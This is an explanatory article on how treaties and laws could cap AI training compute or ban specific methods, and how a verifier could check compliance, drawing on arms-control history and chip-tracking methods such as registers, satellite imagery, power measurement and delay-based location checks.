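# Verifying limits on AI training: coarse compute caps and fine-grained bans

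## What do coarse limits and fine-grained bans restrict?

Verifying limits on AI training means checking whether a company or state follows a rule about how it develops AI. The rule may be part of a domestic law or a treaty. Coarse limits restrict quantities, such as the number of chips a country owns or the amount of computation that goes into one model. Fine-grained bans forbid a particular training method, kind of data, capability, use or line of research.

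No treaty of this kind is in force, but detailed drafts exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets one out article by article. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards human extinction as a serious risk of advanced AI. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards AI that is far better than people at every mental task. The draft is useful even to readers who reject its premise, because it combines nearly every kind of rule and gives specific numbers for them.

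Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, borrow two terms from computer security: the prover, which must show that it complies, and the verifier, which checks. A prover may be a company that answers to its own government, or a government that answers for every company on its soil. The verifier may be a regulator, a rival state's inspectors or an international inspectorate. In nuclear arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency checks as a third party. Much of the research addresses the hardest case, in which rival states check each other. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask in effect how the United States and China could do this, and they assume that anyone who cheats will have the resources of a state.

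### Chips, models and training runs

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. Training sets the parameters. A language model receives text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens in a long first stage called pre-training. Post-training follows, in shorter stages (fine-tuning, reinforcement learning) that adjust the same parameters so that the model follows instructions or solves problems. Inference is running the finished model on an input to produce an output, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

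Training and running AI models both use AI chips, processors that carry out many multiplications in parallel. Their speed is usually compared with that of Nvidia's H100, which performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Any set of chips with the combined speed of a thousand H100s counts as a thousand H100-equivalents, whoever made them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Data centres house thousands of such chips, with the cables, power supply and cooling that let them work as one machine. Baker and colleagues estimate that frontier development in early 2025 used close to hundreds of thousands of chips. The same chip can generally both train and run models, so a chip count shows what the owner could do with the chips, but not whether they are being used for training or for running models.

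The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, in floating-point operations or FLOP. For a language model a rule of thumb gives the figure:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is approximately the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about twice as many operations, so four more. Inference needs only the first two. In an example from the European Commission's guidance on the EU AI Act, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which fits the rule.

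A compute cap limits the total computation used in training but lets the developer choose how to divide it between model size and training data. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, as does a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens. A cap of 10^24 FLOP allows both, and a cap of 10^23 FLOP prohibits both. A cap on model size doesn't limit the amount of training data. A cap of 10 billion parameters would prohibit the larger model but allow the smaller one, even if the developer trained it on ten times as much text, using ten times the computation.

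### From coarse to fine

The coarsest rule caps how many chips a party may own. A treaty could, for instance, allow each state a million H100-equivalents. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no such cap, but it includes two similar limits. It lets the coalition's governing council limit how many AI chips the world makes in a year, and it forbids any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents outside declared, monitored sites. Limiting a cluster's chips also limits how quickly it can reach a compute threshold, since total computation is speed multiplied by time. Running efficiently, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. A small unmonitored cluster can thus do modest work, but would be a very slow way to break the 10^24 limit.

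A second coarse rule bans all training. The owner keeps the chips and may run existing models on them, but may not make or alter a model. Monitoring in the draft treaty starts from this distinction between inference and training. If inspectors cannot be sure that a site's chips are not being used for prohibited work, the chips must stay switched off.

The draft treaty also caps individual training runs. It bans any run above 10^24 FLOP, requires prior approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and requires no approval below 10^22. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, mainly to prevent large modifications of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and no treaty could recall the many whose parameters had been published. The main ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3,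 a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a similar limit, legally binding in every signatory state, which an international agency could lower as algorithms improve.

A parameter cap would work the same way, for example by forbidding models with more than 100 billion parameters. The closest legal provision is Recital 98 of the EU AI Act, which uses parameter count to classify models, not to limit their size. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the recital treats models with at least one billion parameters as general enough to handle many different tasks.

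Approved-methods rules restrict how developers train models, rather than how much compute they use. Under the draft treaty, any training run above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on a list that the coalition's technical body maintains. These methods include the model's architecture, the training algorithm, how the developer selects or generates data, and how the work is split across chips. The rules don't cover methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged, such as clever prompting. New methods are forbidden until approved, which reverses the usual presumption that they are allowed.

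The remaining rules are bans on specific content:

- **Data.** Baker and colleagues give the example of prohibited biological sequence data, which a developer might honestly declare and still be in breach for using.
- **Capabilities.** A rule might require that a model score below some level on a test of a dangerous skill, such as help with weapons of mass destruction.
- **Uses.** Since 2 December 2026 the EU has prohibited AI systems whose intended purpose is to generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the prohibition also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material, if the provider has not taken adequate safety measures. That second limb comes close to a ban on a capability.
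- **Research.** The draft treaty restricts work that would greatly improve the training of general-purpose models or cut the computation they need. It also restricts training methods that spread a run over scattered sites to escape monitoring, and the design of better AI chips. A technical body would sort restricted topics into "controlled" ones, which states must monitor, and "prohibited" ones.

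"Coarse" describes what a rule measures and has little to do with how severe it is. A ban on all training is about as coarse as a rule can be, and it would stop the development of every new model, including harmless ones. The EU's ban on "nudifier" applications is fine-grained and affects few developers. Exceptions can make a coarse limit partly fine-grained. Scher and colleagues allow carve-outs from their FLOP limits for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. To check that a large run really is medical, a verifier needs to know something about its content as well as how much compute it uses.

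Scher and colleagues combine coarse limits with fine-grained bans because, they argue, larger training runs and better algorithms both increase capability, so limiting only one would let the other continue. Their draft includes research restrictions even though they call these controversial and normally a bad idea. Someone who expects algorithms to improve slowly, or who wants only a few years' delay, has much less reason to accept these restrictions.

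### What present law does with the numbers

Existing laws include compute thresholds that impose duties on developers that exceed them. Unlike caps, these thresholds allow developers to continue training.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, the provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A lower figure of 10^23 FLOP helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission's *General FAQ* equates that amount with training a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset, which would be about 17 trillion tokens by the rule of thumb.

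These duties have applied since August 2025. The EU's AI Office gained its full powers of investigation and enforcement over them on 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Amendments that took effect a few days earlier delayed parts of the Act, but the delays that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes concern "high-risk" systems, which are classified by their purpose rather than by how much computation went into them.

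California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Under the statutory text on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in yearly revenue are classed as "large frontier developers" and have the heaviest obligations. The law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, observed in mid-November that nothing in the state's law sets a standard a frontier model must meet before release. That may change, as the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards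 and oversight a day later in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). New York and Illinois have also passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

A company that uses 10^27 FLOP to train a model therefore breaks neither the European nor the Californian law, as long as it meets the duties they impose. The draft treaty would forbid the same run because it exceeds the treaty's compute limit by a factor of 1,000.

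California nonetheless faces a question that any treaty would face: whether someone other than the developer can verify that a model meets the definitions behind the threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update those definitions, and the statute requires it to consider this question among other factors.

### Why rules usually target compute

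Most people who worry about AI worry about what models can do, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability directly. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP of a run in advance. Compute therefore serves as a proxy for capability, though it becomes a less reliable indicator of danger as algorithms improve.

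Compute is also the input that an outsider can most easily oversee. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons: frontier AI requires compute, large amounts of it are physically detectable, its owner can deny it to others, anyone can measure it in standard units, and few companies make or hold it. Data and algorithms lack most of these properties because they are files, which fit on a drive and can be copied in moments, so a party that hands over one copy may have kept another. Electricity is measurable, but factories and cities use it too, so Baker and colleagues conclude that a verifier can account for AI chips less intrusively than for electricity.

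Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research, few enough to list by name. But finding out what those people are working on requires interviews, informants or surveillance.

Chips, by contrast, pass through a handful of firms before they reach a data centre. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory used alongside AI chips. China is building its own supply chain, which weakens this advantage but has not yet removed it.

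All of this applies to large operations. Baker and colleagues limit most of their methods to work that uses thousands of high-end chips for months, and they acknowledge that a small model may often be enough for a narrow military purpose. A ban on training with weapons data could be verifiable for a frontier model but nearly impossible to verify for a specialised model that fits on a few machines in an office.

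## What must a verifier see to check each kind of rule?

Baker and colleagues assume that anyone who owns or uses AI chips on a large scale must first declare where the chips are and what work they have done. In their scheme, a verifier then checks whether the declarations are accurate, whether the declared work is allowed, and whether the declarations leave anything out.

### The four checks

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A company could break the rule in four ways, and each check addresses one of them.

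- **1A, accuracy.** The company declares a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP that really took four times as much. The verifier must establish that the declared computation did produce the declared model or output.
- **1B, compliance.** The company honestly declares a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP and hopes that nobody notices the breach. The verifier must test whether accurately declared work has the properties that the rule requires.
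- **2A, undeclared use.** The company makes two runs on chips that it has declared, but reports only one. The verifier must account for the full working time of the known chips.
- **2B, undeclared chips.** The company trains the model in a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about, or on chips scattered over many sites. The verifier must establish that no such collection of chips exists.

If all four checks succeed, a large violation is impossible. The scheme builds on the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether a state's declaration is both correct and complete. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the agency originally neglected completeness. It concentrated on the nuclear sites that states declared and repeatedly failed to detect the ones they hid. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite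 the inspections, and governments greatly strengthened the system afterwards.

A verification scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a cheat will choose the route the verifier is least likely to detect. If three checks would each catch 95 per cent of violations and a fourth only 20 per cent, the verifier would catch a careful cheat about 20 per cent of the time. Small violations can also add up across checks, for example when part of a forbidden project uses unreported time on known chips and the rest uses hidden chips. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, such as setting each check's threshold at half the overall threshold.

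### Which rules need which checks

Verifying a cap on chip ownership requires only check 2B. Owners declare their chips, and the verifier adds them up and looks for undeclared ones, without needing to know what the chips are used for.

Verifying a rule about the content of models, data or code requires all four. For example, to check a ban on training large models with certain biological data, the verifier must know of every large cluster (2B), account for its working time (2A), confirm that the declared runs used the declared data (1A), and search that data for forbidden material (1B).

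Even a coarse cap on FLOP per run needs all four. A verifier can't know the size of the largest run without knowing what every large cluster did. The coarse rule saves effort mainly at 1B, where the verifier compares one number with a limit instead of searching a dataset or testing a model. Baker and colleagues likewise observe that rules on models, data and code may look very different, but that much of the work of checking them is the same, because each requires identifying which models, data and code a party used.

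Other rules require less checking. If a rule covers only training, the verifier can ignore the details of inference, provided it can confirm that chips declared for other purposes are not being used for training. If a rule only requires a company to do something, such as serve customers the model it advertises rather than a cheaper one, the verifier needs to do only check 1A, because hidden chips elsewhere would not affect whether the company complies.

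### What the verifier would learn

The table lists, for each kind of rule, the information that a person or machine must examine and the least that the verifier's own staff would have to be told. The secrecy levels are approximate.

| Rule | What must be seen | How secret it is | Who is harmed if it leaks | Least the verifier could be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on chips owned | Locations and numbers of chips | Low to moderate | The state, whose data centres become easier to target | Whether each site matches its declaration and the total is under the cap |
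| Ban on all training | Power use, or traffic between chips | Moderate | The operator, whose pattern of work becomes visible | Yes or no: did any training take place? |
| Cap on FLOP per run | Training records, such as chips used, running time, model size and amount of data | High | The developer, whose rivals learn its plans and efficiency | Yes or no: was every run under the cap? |
| Cap on parameters | The model's architecture | High | The developer, whose rivals can copy the design | Yes or no: is the model under the cap? |
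| Approved methods only | Training code and architecture | Very high | The developer, whose rivals can copy its methods | Yes or no: are all the methods on the list? |
| Ban on kinds of data | Training data | Very high | The developer, and people or agencies whose information is in the data | Yes or no: is forbidden data present? |
| Ban on capabilities | Weights, at least well enough to run tests on the model | Very high | The developer and its state, if a rival obtains the model | Yes or no: did the model score below the limit? |
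| Ban on uses | User prompts and the model's outputs | Very high | Users, including patients and government agencies | Yes or no: did a forbidden use occur? |
| Ban on research | Staff testimony and the code of experiments | High | Staff who speak out, and their employer | Whether a prohibited project exists |

Declarations of how chips are used are much more sensitive than declarations of who owns them. Baker and colleagues argue that a competitor can do little with the address of a data centre, whereas declarations of use contain the weights and algorithms on which an AI company's business depends. An enemy could use the addresses to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

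Checking inference afterwards requires someone to store users' prompts, which is a problem even before anyone inspects them because they may include medical records or classified intelligence. Some AI companies now let customers choose to have nothing stored. Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could keep their own logs, or that the company could store only a random sample for a few days. Storage would add roughly 0.01 per cent to the cost of running the model.

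Staff testimony can help with all four checks, but the number of potential witnesses varies. Researchers, managers and the people who deceive the verifier would know about a false declaration. A hidden data centre would also involve builders, maintenance and security staff, chip and energy suppliers, and people in finance and procurement. The check for hidden data centres, which requires the least confidential information from a developer, therefore has the widest range of possible informants.

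A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, while the weights of a large model or a full training dataset can take up terabytes, so a verifier that receives only such answers has almost no way to steal a model through them. The verifier can even keep its test questions secret from the developer, which makes cheating harder, as long as the developer can confirm that only a "pass" or "fail" comes out. Longer answers are more useful for investigating a suspicious result, but Baker and colleagues warn that a few kilobytes could be enough to reveal an algorithm. The minimum in the last column also depends on having equipment that both sides trust to examine the secret material, because otherwise someone from the verifier's side has to examine it.

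### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) describe the same difficulty in arms control. They argue that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage. When no level of access meets both requirements, the states have no workable deal, even if both would be better off without an arms race.

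Their model has one state that could secretly arm and another that watches it. If the watcher relies only on its own intelligence, the first state will keep to a deal when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

k is the cost of trying to arm for one period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and G is how much better off the state would be if it succeeded than if it were caught and punished. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war, and so the most the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and δ discounts the future. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, either because the watcher detects the attempt or because success reveals it. If λ is 0.1, raising τ from 0.2 to 0.9 raises the chance of losing the reward from 28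 to 91 per cent.

Inspections raise τ, which makes compliance more attractive. But the watcher can also learn from them where to strike or how weak the other side is. If it learns too much, it may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by honouring the deal.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq in the 1990s. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspectors could not rule out such work without learning how to reach him, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspections to protect the regime, American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, and the misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

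A neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state complies, like the yes-or-no answers in the table, would in principle remove the trade-off. In practice, both sides must believe that the inspectorate is impartial and free of the other side's spies, which Iraq had good reason to doubt.

### Counting and inspecting in arms control

States have most often agreed to limit things they could count from outside. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because the ships took years to build, mostly in the open, where spies and journalists could see them. Limits on aircraft failed in the same period. Civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so only inspection could have verified a limit, and Britain feared inspectors would discover how depleted its military stocks were.

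The United States and the Soviet Union followed a similar course with nuclear missiles. In 1964 they failed to agree on a freeze, partly because the Americans demanded inspections on the ground. In the 1970s the SALT agreements limited long-range missile launchers, and compliance was checked mainly by satellite. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this change. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives more weight to a change in how the missiles were based. In the early 1960s Soviet military missiles and civilian space rockets stood on similar launch pads, but by the end of the decade the military was moving its missiles into underground silos, which allowed American analysts to tell the two apart.

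On-site inspection came later, for weapons that satellites could not track. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces banned missiles that were small and easy to move at night. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The negotiators settled on narrower access, which included a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Later treaties extended inspections to long-range missiles. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest of these inspection systems, each of which followed a weaker one.

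When the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on access, they sometimes narrowed the rule. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Underground tests required inspections because seismographs could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

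### How well the comparison fits AI chips

Vaynman and Volpe classify military technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish the military version from its civilian counterpart, and by how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Integration matters because an inspector of a widely used technology will see many unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 technologies.

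| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: satellites were enough for the first limits | Warships and aircraft: states relied on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel production: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites from the 1970s: almost no agreements |

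They call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone" for arms control and place AI there. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A nuclear inspector learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. But they argue that an inspector of AI models would need access to algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, which could expose much of a country's military and economy.

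This argument is weakest against caps on chips. Vaynman and Volpe are concerned with telling military AI from civilian AI, but an ownership cap applies to both, so the verifier doesn't have to distinguish them. Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and checked the ban without inspectors, but their economies would have lost the use of cars and lorries. An ownership cap involves a milder version of the same trade-off, because the restriction on harmless uses is what makes it easier to verify.

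The historical evidence on chips is also thin. Vaynman and Volpe's data set leaves out components such as microprocessors. They expect most of the excluded technologies to be hard to distinguish and widely used, but add that states have had little to gain from limiting them. The absence of past agreements is therefore weak evidence about whether a chip limit could work.

The comparison with missile launchers fails for rules on what chips do, because AI chips can do many kinds of work. A silo has one purpose, so counting silos came close to measuring the threat. A better satellite would find more data centres, but it wouldn't show which models they were training or running. Nuclear fuel plants are a closer match, because inspectors have to go inside to see whether the work is peaceful. But a fuel plant holds few unrelated secrets, while one data centre may serve a chatbot, an intelligence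 agency and an army. Daley notes that a verifier checking a compute threshold could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security.

Others are more hopeful. Baker concludes that preparation could make the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements through chips no worse than those managed in nuclear arms control, provided that engineers develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what is on them. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that the rules must also cover secret AI work by armies and intelligence agencies. Like Vaynman and Volpe, they are pessimistic about verifying detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons.

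The disagreement depends largely on whether a machine can examine the secret material and report only whether the rule was followed. Vaynman and Volpe assume that verification would require disclosure to the other side. If they are right, most fine-grained rules do belong in the dead zone. A working machine would make checking a data centre more like monitoring the missile factory with the sensor at its gate.

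Even then, the answers together could reveal more than each does alone. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that technology that improves monitoring does not always make agreement easier, because the same information can be used for espionage. In Daley's example, a series of routine compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when an analyst combines the reports with satellite images, power use and hiring records. The inspected state may respond by reporting less, which leaves the verifier less certain and gives it a reason to demand more access.

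## How can a verifier find and count the chips?

Verifying a cap on chips, or a duty to keep them at declared sites, requires an inventory. The verifier takes the number of chips that factories have made, subtracts those that inspectors have seen destroyed, and compares the result with the number at declared sites. If the sites have fewer chips than expected, either the records are wrong or somebody is keeping chips elsewhere.

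*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups methods by the cooperation they require. Satellite images, energy data, customs records, financial records and informants can be used without access to the suspected state's sites. Inspections of data centres and chip factories need that state's permission. Location tracking needs the cooperation of chip makers, who have to build special features into the chips.

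In its *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recommends tracking chips rather than looking for data centres, because many data centres train no AI and the concentrated chip supply chain is easier to secure.

### Production, sales and customs records

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would start counting chips at the factory. They would monitor the production of memory and processors, then testing, packaging and assembly, and track each finished chip until it is installed at a declared site. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Some production lines make both AI and smartphone chips, but AI chips are easy to tell apart by their large amount of fast memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also estimate a factory's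 maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines. This estimate would reveal gross under-reporting, but not a few missing crates of chips.

To find chips already in use, the verifier has to work backwards through several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. These records reliably identify the first buyer, but they often don't show where a chip went after that buyer resold it.

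The smuggling of Nvidia chips into China shows how much such records can miss. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

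Epoch AI, a research group, reached this number in two ways. It added up the chips allegedly diverted according to indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the sum for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the amount that each probably sold, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates roughly agree, which is reassuring, but nobody has measured how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumed that about a quarter is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

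Comparing import records with a physical count can reveal that chips are missing. According to Epoch AI's data, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at the company's sites. The comparison did not show where the other roughly 50,000 were, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

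Customs data are most useful for spotting a surge of imports that a region's declared data centres cannot explain, and less useful when the paperwork is false. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes sellers who worked through shell companies abroad and relabelled shipments as tea or toys. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) identified at least 56 restricted chips in the purchasing contracts of Chinese universities and research institutions, and found that such chips are often part of large orders for many other products. That is a tiny number, but the review covered only contracts.

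Smuggling under export controls only partly shows how a country might cheat on a treaty. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so the authorities there have no reason to look for them, whereas a treaty would require China to find and declare them. But a government that wanted to hide chips could start with those already missing from the manufacturer's records.

Nvidia's records also leave out chips that China makes itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a generous estimate of 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, with about 5 per cent of the computing power Nvidia produced, and the share falls in later years. That is still a lot of chips to leave uncounted, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's.

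### Satellite images and electricity use

An H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. Ten thousand of them need 7 megawatts before cooling, and a site with several hundred thousand uses as much electricity as a small city. Such a site needs a substation and transmission lines, which show up in ordinary satellite images, and it gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents this way.

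Satellite images can also be used to check what companies publish about their own sites, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out. Taking them requires no permission, and several arms control treaties have forbidden the parties to interfere with each other's satellites. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI compute, which would give the US government some evidence even without an agreement.

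Aluminium smelters and desalination plants draw about as much power as data centres, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every smelter to check that none has become a data centre. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could also build a data centre underground or beside a power station, where it would be harder to detect.

A verifier that can measure the electricity reaching a site can estimate the most computation the site could perform. The estimate is rough, and the verifier needs to know the type of chip, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The method is of little use below about 1,000 chips, because an H100 uses only as much power as a home, and 16 of them use as much as a short street.

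### Registers and inspections

Under the draft treaty, each state would have 120 days to give the coalition's technical body a register of every set of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected. States would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would still count until inspectors had confirmed its destruction, since otherwise a state could report working chips as scrap.

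Parties can also dispute how to convert the register into a total, because H100-equivalents measure only speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses a similar measure but warns that memory and software also affect how useful a chip is, so two stocks with the same total may not be equally useful.

Inspectors would visit the sites and compare serial numbers with the register. They need not read every one. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing and inspectors check *n* serial numbers at random, the chance that they notice is approximately

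1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips but has moved 500 of them elsewhere. A random check of 60 serial numbers would detect this about 95 per cent of the time. If only 10 chips were missing, the same check would detect it about 6 per cent of the time. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a large diversion from one site, but not small losses from many sites.

Between visits, seals and cameras can show whether anyone has opened a rack or removed equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency already puts numbered seals on nuclear material. Wasil and colleagues also suggest stationing inspectors permanently at some sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do in their 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. MIRI considers inspections and cameras almost ready for use because they need no new technology.

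The main obstacle is the number of sites. New START, the later treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, which would be too few if a country kept its chips in thousands of buildings. The draft treaty would therefore let large data centres stay where they are but require owners of smaller clusters to move their chips into a manageable number of monitored facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would have to be able to reach each facility from an international airport within 12 hours.

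Routine inspections cover only the sites that a state declares. The draft lets a party request a challenge inspection, modelled on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, when satellite images, sales records or a whistleblower give it grounds to suspect a hidden site. Short notice is important because a state could move racks of servers before the inspectors arrive, which it couldn't do with a nuclear fuel plant.

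### Location checks by signal delay

A chip can also help prove where it is. In the usual design, a server at a known place (a landmark) sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometres. In optical fibre, where light is about a third slower, the limit is closer to 1,000. Someone can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the area where the chip could be.

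The result is a rough location, which may be enough to enforce an export control, such as by checking whether a chip has left Malaysia for China. A treaty that requires chips to stay at declared sites needs a more precise location. Moving a chip 10 kilometres adds only about a tenth of a millisecond to the round trip in fibre, and ordinary variation in network traffic can hide that. The reply also doesn't show what the chip is doing. A chip that doesn't reply may be in a secret data centre or switched off.

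The method also depends on the key staying secret. MIRI warns that existing chips are not secure enough to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and using another device to answer in the chip's place. Scher and colleagues therefore treat location checks through firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip) as a supplement, mainly useful against private owners of small clusters. They also note that owners of existing chips could decline to install the firmware update.

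*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia H100s. But in late 2025 Scher and colleagues, citing a 2024 estimate, expected that making chip security strong enough to resist a state would take two to five years, with weaker versions possible within months. They knew of no significant progress since that estimate.

In the United States, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. The bill that would require it, or something like it, is the Chip Security Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable mechanisms:

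- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic certification by an American-headquartered company that it still controls the chips
- location checks by signal delay through a trusted landmark server
- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves

Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. The committee's text would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to impose a mechanism on covered chips in foreign countries. As of 8 December the bill was not yet law, but the House had included it in its annual defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a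 Bloomberg report, said that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

The bill may not lead to location checks at all. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that any one of the listed mechanisms would be enough and that the Commerce Department would choose which one. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also criticises the word "periodic", because a buyer who knows when auditors are coming can move chips beforehand.

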